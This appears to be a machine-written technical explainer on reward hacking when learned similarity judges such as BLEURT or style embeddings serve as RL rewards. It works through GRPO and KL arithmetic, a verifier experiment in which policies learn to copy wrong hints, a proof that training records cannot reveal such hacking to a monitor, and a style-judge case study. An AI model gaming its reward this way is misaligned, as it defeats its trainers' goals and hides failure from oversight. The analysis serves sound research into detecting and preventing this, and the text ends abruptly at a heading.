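# Exploitation of false positives in learned similarity judges used as reward signals

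## Similarity judges, false positives and training by reward

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues trained an English-to-German translation model to raise its score on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference translation. The model began producing nearly the same German hotel review for hundreds of unrelated English sentences, and its BLEURT scores stayed high.

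BLEURT is a similarity judge, a learned model that scores how closely an output matches a target. The target can be a text, as it is for BLEURT, or an author's style, a speaker's voice, a teacher model's answers or a written instruction. The model being trained is called the policy. For a given prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and training changes these probabilities. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. When the judge's score is the reward, it can rise because outputs match the target better or because the policy produces more false positives, which are outputs that the judge scores as matches although they do not match the target. A false negative is an output that matches the target but that the judge scores as a non-match.

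Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which training shifts probability towards outputs that score well while performance on the true objective gets worse. The looser definition suits similarity judges better, since a rising score with no improvement in quality is already a failure.

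### Three kinds of judge

A hand-written rule can check whether two strings are identical, but it often fails when the same answer is written in different ways. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a rule may treat as different answers. Learned judges are used because of such failures, and because it is hard to see what rule could compare style or voice.

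One kind compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a text, image or sound. The judge embeds the output and the target, treats the two lists as arrows u and v, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are. Length doesn't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. *StyleDistance* (2024), a study of style embeddings, uses the cosine similarity between two documents' embeddings to judge whether the same person wrote both. If the embeddings encode topic along with style, two texts about the same topic will look similar in style.

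A discriminator is a judge trained to tell the policy's outputs from genuine examples of the target, and it gives a high reward to outputs that look genuine. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), the discriminator learns to tell a teacher model's answers from those of the student model in training. The reward therefore depends on which student answers the discriminator was trained on, a point that *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives formally. Developers can keep updating a discriminator as the policy changes, or they can stop. A judge that stays fixed while the policy trains against it is called a frozen judge. Embedding models and language-model judges are usually frozen.

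The remaining kind is a language model that reads the output alongside a reference and decides whether they match. Some of these judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and others give only the verdict. The reference can also be a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for one prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) have a language model mark each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. BLEURT is also a language model that reads both texts, but it outputs a number instead of a verdict.

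### From scores to a changed policy

Most recent work trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In each round of training, the policy samples a group of outputs for one prompt, and the judge scores each output. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 outputs per prompt, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) samples 16. GRPO converts each score into an advantage, which measures the output relative to the others in its group. It then updates the policy's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next round samples from the updated policy. Outputs sampled from the current policy are called on-policy data.

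The advantage of output i in a group of G outputs with scores r₁ to r_G is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the target is a novelist's style, and the policy samples four passages. Passage A is a good imitation and scores 0.6. Passage B is a meaningless string of the novelist's favorite phrases, but the judge gives it 0.9. Passages C and D are poor attempts and score 0.4 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the advantages are +0.34 for A, +1.37 for B, −0.34 for C and −1.37 for D. The false positive's advantage is four times that of the genuine match. If the judge had given B the 0.3 it deserved, A's advantage would have been +1.39 with the same score of 0.6, so the false positive removes most of A's advantage.

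If a judge scores every output too high by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the error. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can enlarge small differences. With scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, the best output gets an advantage of +1.41, slightly more than passage B got for scoring 0.4 above the mean. Differences this small between cosine similarities may well be noise, so some researchers drop the division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that doing so gives less weight to prompts on which nearly every output fails and a few succeed, and these may be the prompts from which the model can learn the most.

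Training usually includes a KL penalty as well, a cost on moving the policy's output distribution away from its starting point. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages, over the policy's outputs, the logarithm of new probability divided by old. In the simplest version, training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the reference policy is normally the model as it was before training and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty restrains reward hacking, but only by price. Suppose passage B starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and climbs to 1 in 2, while everything else shrinks in proportion. The divergence is then about 2.8, and at β = 0.04 the cost is 0.11. If B scores 0.9 and the other outputs average 0.4, the expected reward has meanwhile risen by 0.25. The move pays. A move of the same size towards genuine matches would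 cost exactly as much, since the penalty contains no information about the target.

The penalty coefficient of 0.04 comes from DeepSeekMath. For R1, DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the starting point moved during training. GRPO weighs the penalty against normalised advantages rather than raw rewards, which changes the calculation but leaves the same kind of trade-off. DeepSeek-AI also used no learned judges in its rewards for reasoning tasks, because it had observed that large-scale training leads to hacking of such judges.

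### Counting a judge's errors

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 100 really match the target, and a judge that gives each a yes or a no.

| | Judge: match | Judge: non-match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matches the target | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Output does not match | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-matching outputs that the judge accepts, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of matching outputs that it rejects, here 10%. Recall is the share of matching outputs that it accepts, here 90%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that match, here only 90 of 135, or 67%, even though the judge classifies 94.5% of all outputs correctly.

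Precision also depends on how often the policy's outputs match the target. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs match and the judge's error rates stay the same, it accepts 18 genuine matches and 49 false ones, and precision drops to 27%. This matters most for hard targets early in training, when genuine matches are rare.

Published false positive rates do not all use the same denominator. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, defines the rate as above. Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on medical criteria, but this is a share of all verdicts, since it adds up to 100% with their 6.8% false negatives and 82.9% agreement. Calculated this way, the false positive rate of the judge in the table is 4.5% instead of 5%, and the gap widens when most outputs match.

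Many judges output a graded score, which needs a threshold to become a yes or no. The judge accepts everything that scores at or above the threshold. Raising the threshold removes false positives but adds false negatives. For the four passages, the judge accepts A and B at a threshold of 0.5, and with rewards of 1 and 0 each gets an advantage of +1. At 0.7 it accepts only B, which gets +1.73, while A, the good imitation, gets −0.58, the same as the two poor attempts. No threshold accepts A and rejects B, because the judge scores B higher than A.

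The order of scores also matters when training uses the raw score without a threshold. A false positive is then a non-matching output that scores at least as high as genuine matches. Wang and colleagues similarly describe a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true objective's ordering of outputs.

### What a rising reward can mean

A rising reward curve looks the same whether the policy has learned to match the target, the judge is making mistakes, or the judge is measuring the wrong thing. Telling these cases apart requires a held-out judge, which measures the result but was never part of the reward.

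To study this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and scientific questions against one judge, and had three stronger language models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. They counted an error by the training judge when all three models rejected a criterion it had credited. The most common error was marking a criterion as met when it asked for two things and the answer contained only one. A more accurate judge reduces errors like these.

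A stronger judge helps much less when the rubric itself is flawed. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the three held-out models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers had become more complete by about one point, less accurate by 0.85 and less concise by almost three. The judge mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric did not describe a good answer. About 90% of its weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid.

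Embedding judges have the same weakness, but it is harder to see because nobody can read their criteria. Researchers have used the embedding model LUAR to score style transfer, but its embeddings also reflect content, and *StyleDistance* argues that this undermines it as a measure of style.

If the held-out judges favour the trained policy both with and without the rubric, the policy has most likely matched the target. This is not proof, because held-out judges can share blind spots with the judge in the reward, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule this out for their own panel. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation and safety failures, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make the related point that a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism behind it.

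Whether an output is a false positive also depends on how precisely someone has stated the target. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a match if the target is the answer, but a false positive if the target is sound reasoning. In mathematics one can choose between these targets and write the choice down, but there is no such clear choice for literary style. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that its model's outputs may reflect artifacts of the reward design.

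### Test pairs and the policy's own outputs

Developers normally check a judge before training on pairs with known answers, such as passages by the right author and by others, or replies that people have marked right or wrong. The measured error rate is an average over that test set, but the policy produces a different mix of outputs. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of ordinary non-matches and every piece of gibberish. A test set of human writing contains no gibberish, so the measured false positive rate is 2%. If gibberish makes up a tenth of the policy's non-matching outputs, the same judge has a false positive rate of 11.8% on them.

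Huang and colleagues found such a case when they fine-tuned a small language model to judge whether a mathematical answer agrees with a reference. Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision on labelled answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. After about 450 steps of training a policy against this judge, the reward rose sharply, while the reward that GPT-4o assigned as an independent check fell steeply towards the end. The policy had started answering with a single character such as "{" or with long runs of meaningless text. The judge had scored worse on the labelled answers before fine-tuning, but training against that earlier version caused no such collapse and produced a better policy, which averaged 57.3 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6. Language models, not people, had written the labelled answers, so using machine-written test data is not enough by itself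 if the models that wrote it never trained against the judge.

A judge's false positive rate can vary with the model it judges, even without any training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge other models' mathematical solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models' wrong solutions are harder to catch because they reason consistently from an early mistake, while weak models' solutions contradict themselves. The judges had no reference answer, and the experiment compared different models rather than one model changing during training, so the result only suggests what might happen as a policy improves.

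Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs, at the start of training and again at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show why the second measurement is needed. They tested their judges on answers from the untrained policy, which is about as close as a test before training can get to the outputs scored during training, but the weaker judge's errors still grew once training began.

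## How training multiplies a judge's false positives

The weaker judge stayed the same during training, so its errors grew because the policy changed. A short calculation gives the size of this effect in an idealised case.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. Take two possible outputs for one prompt, with rewards r₁ and r₂, and move a tiny amount of probability from output 2 to output 1. Per unit of probability, the expected reward changes by r₁ − r₂ and the penalty by β × [log(new₁/old₁) − log(new₂/old₂)]. At the optimum no such move pays in either direction, so the two changes are equal. That can hold for every pair of outputs only if

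new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities for each prompt must still add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore hard training. At β = 0.1, an output that scores 0.1 above another gains on it by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.01, the same gap is worth a factor of 22,000.

How common an output ends up depends on its score and its starting probability, and matching the target helps only if it raises the score. (These values of β apply to raw rewards, so DeepSeekMath's 0.04 is not directly comparable.)

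### A judge that answers yes or no

Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. Before training, 5% of the policy's outputs match the target, and the judge accepts 90% of matches and 5% of non-matches. Accepted matches then make up 4.5% of all outputs (90% of 5%), and false positives make up 4.75% (5% of 95%).

The formula multiplies both groups by the same factor, exp(1/β), so their ratio stays the same however small β becomes. As β approaches zero, the policy produces only accepted outputs, and 4.5 out of every 9.25 of these match the target, which limits correctness to about 49%.

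By contrast, a strict judge that misses half of all matches but never accepts a non-match rewards only 2.5% of outputs at the start. All of these are genuine matches, so training can bring correctness close to 100%.

| β | Matches, lenient judge (accepts 90% of matches, 5% of non-matches) | Matches, strict judge (accepts 50% of matches, no non-matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% |
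| 0.5 | 21% | 18% |
| 0.37 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 48.6% | 99.8% |

With light training the lenient judge is slightly better, because it rewards more of the matches that the policy already produces. Below a β of about 0.37 the strict judge is better, and the gap soon becomes large. But hard training with the strict judge also eliminates the matches that it wrongly rejects, so the policy loses half of its ways of being right, which the table doesn't show. The example also doesn't cover how long a policy needs to find its first reward, which matters in the game experiments that compare the two kinds of error.

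The ceiling applies to each prompt separately, so a precision figure pooled over many prompts can overstate how often outputs will be correct after training. For example, 9% of outputs on an easy prompt might be accepted matches and 1% false positives, while the figures on a hard prompt might be 0.1% and 0.9%. Pooled precision is then 9.1 out of 11, or 83%. But intensive training pushes acceptance towards 100% on both prompts, so correctness approaches 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one, an average of 50%.

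### A judge that gives a graded score

With graded scores, training changes the ratio of false positives to genuine matches. Suppose genuine matches score 0.80 and start at 5% of outputs, while one false positive scores 0.97 and starts at 1 in 100,000. Genuine matches are then 5,000 times as common at the start. At β = 0.02, training multiplies the false positive's frequency relative to genuine matches by exp(0.17/0.02), or about 4,900, which makes the two about equally common. Halving β to 0.01 squares that factor to about 24 million, and the false positive then outnumbers genuine matches by nearly 5,000 to 1.

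To see the whole course of training, let every other output score 0.50.

| β | Genuine matches | False positive | Other outputs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0.001% | 95% | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 0.06% | 49% | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% | under 0.001% | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% | under 0.001% | 0.97 |

Training at β = 0.04 produces a real improvement, but somewhat harder training removes nearly all of it, even as the average score keeps rising.

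Rarity is weak protection against a false positive. The break-even β, at which the false positive becomes as likely as the response it competes with, is the score gap divided by the logarithm of the starting ratio, here 0.17 / log(5,000), or 0.020. If the false positive had started a thousand times rarer, at 1 in 100 million, the break-even β would have fallen to 0.011. Halving the score gap has a larger effect because it halves the break-even β.

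A threshold helps in this example. If the judge gives a reward of 1 to everything that scores 0.80 or more, training multiplies the genuine matches and the false positive by the same factor, so the false positive stays 5,000 times rarer at the optimum. But any common false positive just above the threshold now gets the same reward as the best match.

### Outputs that training never samples

The formula describes an optimum that real training may never reach, because the policy learns from outputs it samples. With 64 samples per prompt, as in DeepSeekMath, an output with a probability of 1 in 100,000 appears on average once in about 1,560 visits to the same prompt. If the false positive works only for that prompt, the policy may well never sample it.

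A false positive that works for every prompt has many more chances to occur during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the company Reflection generated over 100 million outputs in four weeks. In a run of that size, a behaviour with a constant probability of 1 in 100,000 per output would appear about 1,000 times.

A false positive may have to appear more than a few times before training reinforces it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies whether GRPO can teach a model to switch its approach after a failure, against its existing habits. The model learns to switch, and applies this to other rules too, only when the number of groups of sampled outputs that contain a success is above a threshold. For a run that isn't learning, the paper's suggestions include a bigger budget, showing problems more than once and continuing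 the same run instead of restarting it. All of these should also give a rare false positive more chances to be reinforced, although the experiments did not involve a faulty judge.

### An experiment with a verifier that checks two digits

So far, the worst case for a yes/no judge has been a fixed ratio between true and false matches. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) found in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the results of actual training can be much worse. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automated check called the verifier decides the reward.

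In Moya and colleagues' task, the model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint, a 12-digit string that was wrong except for its last two digits, so a model that copied the hint earned full reward. Moya and colleagues call an accepted wrong answer a hack, and the hacked share is the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The verifier was a simple rule rather than a learned judge, but the analysis requires only a fixed check that accepts some wrong outputs.

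A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, was first trained on demonstrations: 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. It was then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight responses per prompt. This training was repeated with five random seeds. The table gives average results on test prompts.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
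| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Each of the three measures moved in the same direction in all five runs. The outcome was similar with a second mixture of demonstrations that had fewer rejected answers, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5% and acceptance rose to 98.8%. These changes took only 320 sampled responses per run. However, the demonstrations had taught the model to copy hints, so the experiment measures how an existing hack spreads, not how a policy discovers one.

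### Why hacking passed the fixed-ratio ceiling

About 44% of accepted responses were correct at the start. As acceptance rose, correctness fell almost to zero. If the share of accepted responses that were correct had stayed fixed, correctness would have risen to about 44%.

The training used no KL penalty, so a policy that always solves the task, one that always copies the hint, and any mixture of the two would all earn the maximum reward. Which of these results depends on the path training takes. In theory, even a small penalty would restore the original ratio of solutions to copied hints, because the policy that produces only accepted outputs, in their original proportions, diverges less from the original policy than any other that produces only accepted outputs. But this requires training to reach the optimum, which is not guaranteed.

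Moya and colleagues illustrate the route with a single prompt that has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response. Each response has its own logit, a number whose exponential sets the response's relative probability. Write p for acceptance, the combined probability of the correct response and the hack. Training by gradient ascent raises the two accepted logits at these rates:

- correct response: (probability of the correct response) × (1 − p)
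- hack: (probability of the hack) × (1 − p)

The KL-penalised optimum adds the same amount, 1/β, to both responses' logits. Gradient ascent adds more to the logit of the more common response because the policy samples and reinforces it more often, so a hack that starts ahead increases its lead.

This example correctly predicts that the hacked share rises, but it underestimates the increase. Starting from the experiment's initial 30.5% correct responses and 39.1% hacks, its equations give a hacked share of about 72% when acceptance reaches 99.4%. The language model's hacked share reached 97.8%.

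The difference probably comes largely from shared parameters. In a language model, an update on one response also changes the probabilities of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this kind of training in which the growth of a response's probability is its current probability times a sum over all responses. Each term contains another response's advantage and a factor that links the two responses. Copying a hint is the same operation on every prompt, so each reinforced copy can strengthen copying on all of them. But a correct solution requires the right entries from that prompt's table. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* describes a similar effect in its own task, where successes under different rules all strengthen one shared mechanism.

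Moya and colleagues give an exact condition for the general case. For each group of responses (correct G, hacks H and rejected N), let g be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. This is the direction in which a change to the parameters raises that logarithm fastest. With q for the hacked share, q grows if and only if

(g_H − g_G) · (g_G − g_N) + q |g_H − g_G|² > 0

They call the left-hand term leakage. It is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. When it is negative, learning to be correct works against the hack. The other term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with q, because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. More hacking therefore creates more pressure towards hacking, unless the gradients change enough to offset it.

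A growing hacked share does not always make the policy worse. Correctness is p(1 − q), so it falls only when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

If acceptance is 70% and the hacked share is 50%, raising acceptance by one point while the hacked share stays constant raises correctness by half a point. If the hacked share also rises by about 0.7 points, correctness does not change.

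In a simpler simulation, the change in correctness over training depended on the starting hacked share. Moya and colleagues had a small neural network choose among fixed responses to eight prompts, set initial acceptance to two thirds, and varied the hacked share. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, it rose for a while and then fell. At 10%, it kept rising for as long as the simulation ran. The first few rounds of a real run can therefore be misleading, since correctness also rose at first in the 30% case.

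The proofs assume exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a verifier that never rejects a correct response. The language-model experiment used sampled outputs and an ordinary optimiser, so the pattern can occur outside those assumptions. However, the experiment tested only one artificial task with a very small model.

### What the training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues also proved that a monitor cannot in general detect the hacking from the record of such a run. Suppose two runs have the same verifier, starting policy and random choices, but every accepted response is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. Both runs sample the same responses, receive the same rewards and make the same updates, so their records are identical. A monitor with only the record must either raise a false alarm on the first run or miss the hacking in the second. For the same reason,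 KL penalties and other forms of regularisation, which use only the policy and the verifier, cannot guarantee that hacks decline without a loss of correct responses. The proof covers the worst case, and a monitor with some independent knowledge of the task can do better.

The result changed in the language-model experiment when Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of accepted responses for correctness and used these independent labels to push the policy away from hacks. Correctness rose from the same 30.5% to 95.2%, with an average of only 72 checks per run. Their method adjusts the correction so that it does not affect the growth of acceptance, which raised correctness earlier in training. A correction without this adjustment did about as well by the end, at 96.1%, so the labels seem to matter more than the adjustment. The labels were always right, but human or model audits of literary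 style, for instance, would sometimes be wrong.

### Over-optimisation and heavy tails

Researchers who work on reward models, which are judges trained to predict human preferences, have long studied the kind of rise and fall seen in the graded example. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. By this definition, the yes/no judge in the fixed-ratio example never causes over-optimisation, because correctness levels off but doesn't fall. The graded judge causes it once β drops somewhat below 0.04.

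Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a synthetic setting. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and they followed its score as policies moved away from their starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for the gold reward:

R(d) = d (a − b log d), with d = √KL

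Here a and b depend on the size of the proxy reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero, the level before training, when d is e times as large. The KL divergence is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The 2024 paper found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. The factor of 7.4 is too uncertain to use for deciding when to stop a run.

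How far true utility can fall depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, which become rare very quickly as they grow, with heavy-tailed errors, which stay relatively common even at large sizes. With light-tailed error, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. With heavy-tailed error, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward but no more true utility than the original model.

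When the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit them by changing very little. Suppose one output in a million has an error of at least a million. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand gains about 1,000 in average reward, while the other 99.9% of its behaviour is unchanged. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, so almost any practical KL penalty is too small to prevent this.

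Kwa and colleagues measured the reward models of the time and found tails consistent with the light-tailed case. Similarity judges usually have bounded scores, since neither a cosine nor a yes/no reward can exceed 1. Their errors therefore cannot be heavy-tailed, and the strict form of the catastrophe is impossible. But the guarantee of arbitrarily high utility holds only if utility has no upper limit, and how well an output can match a target is limited. In the graded example, every score lay between 0 and 1, and the false positive still came to dominate.

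### Which false positives spread

Recent work examines the particular behaviours that training selects, as well as the average reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework quantifies the training pressures on a trait, which most earlier discussion had treated qualitatively. It predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

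An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, contains the same hypothesis. In that model, more diverse training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of these quantities.

Neither work is about similarity judges, but the same reasoning applies to false positives that do not depend on the prompt. More varied prompts would give little protection against them and might even help them spread. Yan and colleagues' German hotel review is one such false positive, whereas a correct translation of one sentence is usually wrong for the next.

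## Literary style: a judge trained to recognise Austen, Dickens, Hardy and Twain

An author's habits should show in any story, so a judge of style has to reward features that recur from prompt to prompt. A policy could therefore raise its score on every story with a stock opening or a handful of period phrases. Jinlong Liu and three colleagues at the University of Birmingham built such a judge and used its score as the main reward for a story-writing model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one policy for each of four books: *Pride and Prejudice*, *A Tale of Two Cities*, *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* and *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*.

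The February 2026 version of *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* does not show that the policies exploited the judge, and it contains little evidence that could rule this out. But it describes the judge in enough detail for a reader to estimate how many false positives were available to exploit.

### Pairs of passages with known authors

The judge is an embedding model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for authorship verification, which means deciding whether one person wrote two texts. It compares each story with a passage from the target book. Without the fine-tuning it would have been a poor judge. Liu and colleagues first tried four existing embedding models, all tuned to match texts by meaning, on passages of 500 to 3,000 words. Two passages by the same author scored on average only 0.05 to 0.07 higher than two by different authors.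 With Alibaba's GTE-large-en-v1.5, the averages were 0.720 for the same author and 0.664 for different authors.

Liu and colleagues took the training texts from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. They used 978 books by 489 authors under four subject headings: adventure stories, historical fiction, fiction about young women, and fiction about relationships between men and women. Both passages in a pair always come from the same heading, so differences in subject between headings don't help the judge. Same-author pairs use passages from two different books, which removes most shared character names. No author appears in both the training and test pairs.

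These controls are partial. Two books by one author usually share a period and its spelling, and often a setting, while two authors under the same heading may have written decades apart. The pairing rules therefore still allow the judge to separate many pairs by these cues alone.

Two original passages by the same author get the label 1, and two by different authors get 0. Liu and colleagues also wanted labels in between, so that a partial imitation would earn partial reward. To make them, they removed between 10% and 90% of the sentences in a passage and had GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, write replacements. For two refilled passages with replaced shares r₁ and r₂, the label is

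s = ((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))², rounded to the nearest tenth

A pair is labelled 0.7 if 30% of each passage is new, and 0.3 if half of each is new. Same-author pairs get labels above 0.5, and different-author pairs get labels below it. Liu and colleagues left out 0.5 as too ambiguous. They ended up with 100,000 training pairs and about 10,000 each for validation and testing.

The labels for pairs of passages by different authors rise and then fall as more of the text is replaced. Two originals get 0. Replacing 40% of one passage and half of the other raises the label to 0.4, but replacing 70% of both lowers it to 0.1. Liu and colleagues justify the middle labels by pointing out that all refills share some vocabulary, since one model wrote them. By that reasoning, the label should keep rising as the machine-written share grows.

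A bigger gap is that the judge is never trained on the kind of pair it compares during policy training. Its training pairs contain either two originals or two refilled passages, but during policy training it compares an entirely machine-written story with an original passage. Its accuracy on pairs of human passages may not carry over to these comparisons.

### The choice among four models

Fine-tuning widened the gap between the similarity scores of same-author and different-author pairs for all four models. The table gives average similarity with standard deviations. The last column, which does not come from the paper, roughly estimates the share of different-author scores above the same-author average, assuming that different-author scores follow a normal distribution.

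| Model | Different authors | Same author | Overlap reported | Estimated share above same-author average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-large | 0.273 ± 0.239 | 0.679 ± 0.178 | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| ModernBERT (legal) | 0.330 ± 0.194 | 0.636 ± 0.136 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.371 ± 0.190 | 0.656 ± 0.154 | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| Nomic | 0.431 ± 0.175 | 0.677 ± 0.131 | 4.0% | 8.0% |

Liu and colleagues chose GTE, although BGE-M3 had the best-centred scores. BGE-M3's midpoint was 0.015 away from the intended boundary of 0.5, while GTE's was 0.026 away. GTE had the widest usable range, with 0.73 between a low different-author score and a high same-author score, compared with 0.47 to 0.55 for the others. It was also best at keeping down the scores of different-author pairs near the boundary, which Liu and colleagues say matters because such false positives can enable reward hacking.

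That is a sensible priority for a reward, since the strict judge in the earlier yes/no example did far better than the lenient one under hard training.

### What an overlap of 0.0% leaves out

The overlap figure compares only the middle half of each distribution, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. An overlap of zero means three quarters of different-author pairs score below the 25th percentile of same-author pairs. It does not limit how high the remaining quarter can score, and those scores matter most once a policy trains against the judge.

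For GTE, the same-author average is 1.7 standard deviations above the different-author average, which gives the estimate of 4.5%. By the same method, about 17% of different-author pairs score above 0.5. GTE still does better than the other three models, so choosing it was reasonable, but it separates authors less cleanly than "0.0%" suggests.

The paper's appendix breaks the scores down by passage length. At 1,500 words, about the length of the stories, different-author pairs average 0.348 with a standard deviation of 0.155, and same-author pairs average 0.663. From these figures, an estimated 2% or so of different-author pairs score above the same-author average. A quarter of different-author pairs score above 0.490, which is a measured figure and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. GTE's different-author averages for the six passage lengths have a mean of 0.356, but the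 main table gives 0.273, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Even a 2% false positive rate is high for a reward signal. The false positive in the earlier graded example started at a rate of 1 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt. If early stories scored like passages by other authors, between a quarter and a half of these 16-story groups would contain at least one story that outscored the average genuine pair.

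Some of these high scores may be deserved, because different people can write alike. Authorship is a convenient label for style, but with this label a high score for a Victorian novelist who imitated Dickens well would count as an error. The estimate therefore counts errors about authorship, and there are probably fewer errors about style.

### What the policy earned reward for

Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues trained the model on demonstrations. GPT-oss-120B, a larger OpenAI model, wrote about 80,000 stories from 50 plots, along with versions in the style of each target book. The style judge then filtered these stories, so the starting policy already favoured writing that the judge scored highly.

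In the GRPO stage, each prompt combined one of the plots with a passage from the target book. Ten plots were set aside for testing, which left 1,800 training prompts and 200 test prompts per author. The reward was

0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

The style score is the judge's raw similarity score. For content, a second language model, OpenChat-3.5, rates grammar, clarity, coherence and concision. The maximum rating is 9, which becomes 0.9 in the reward. The model halves the rating if the story does not follow the plot. The completeness score depends on the story's length and whether it ends with "THE END".

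With these weights, a rise of 0.1 in similarity offsets a loss of two rating points on content. Using the 1,500-word figures, a story that moves from the average different-author score to the 75th percentile of same-author scores gains 0.28, while the content score is worth at most 0.27. The content judge can therefore restrain the policy when style scores are close together, but a large enough gain in the style score outweighs any loss in the content score.

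The KL penalty was very weak. Liu and colleagues tried five values of β on the Twain policy and chose 0.0005, because small values gave higher rewards and smoother training. They used a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, so β applies to raw rewards. At the optimum, if one story's similarity were just 0.01 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's would rise by a factor of about 160,000. A short run will not get near that optimum. Still, the reward used to choose β came mostly from the style judge, so it could be high even if the penalty was too weak to prevent exploitation of that judge.

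### How to read a score of 0.984

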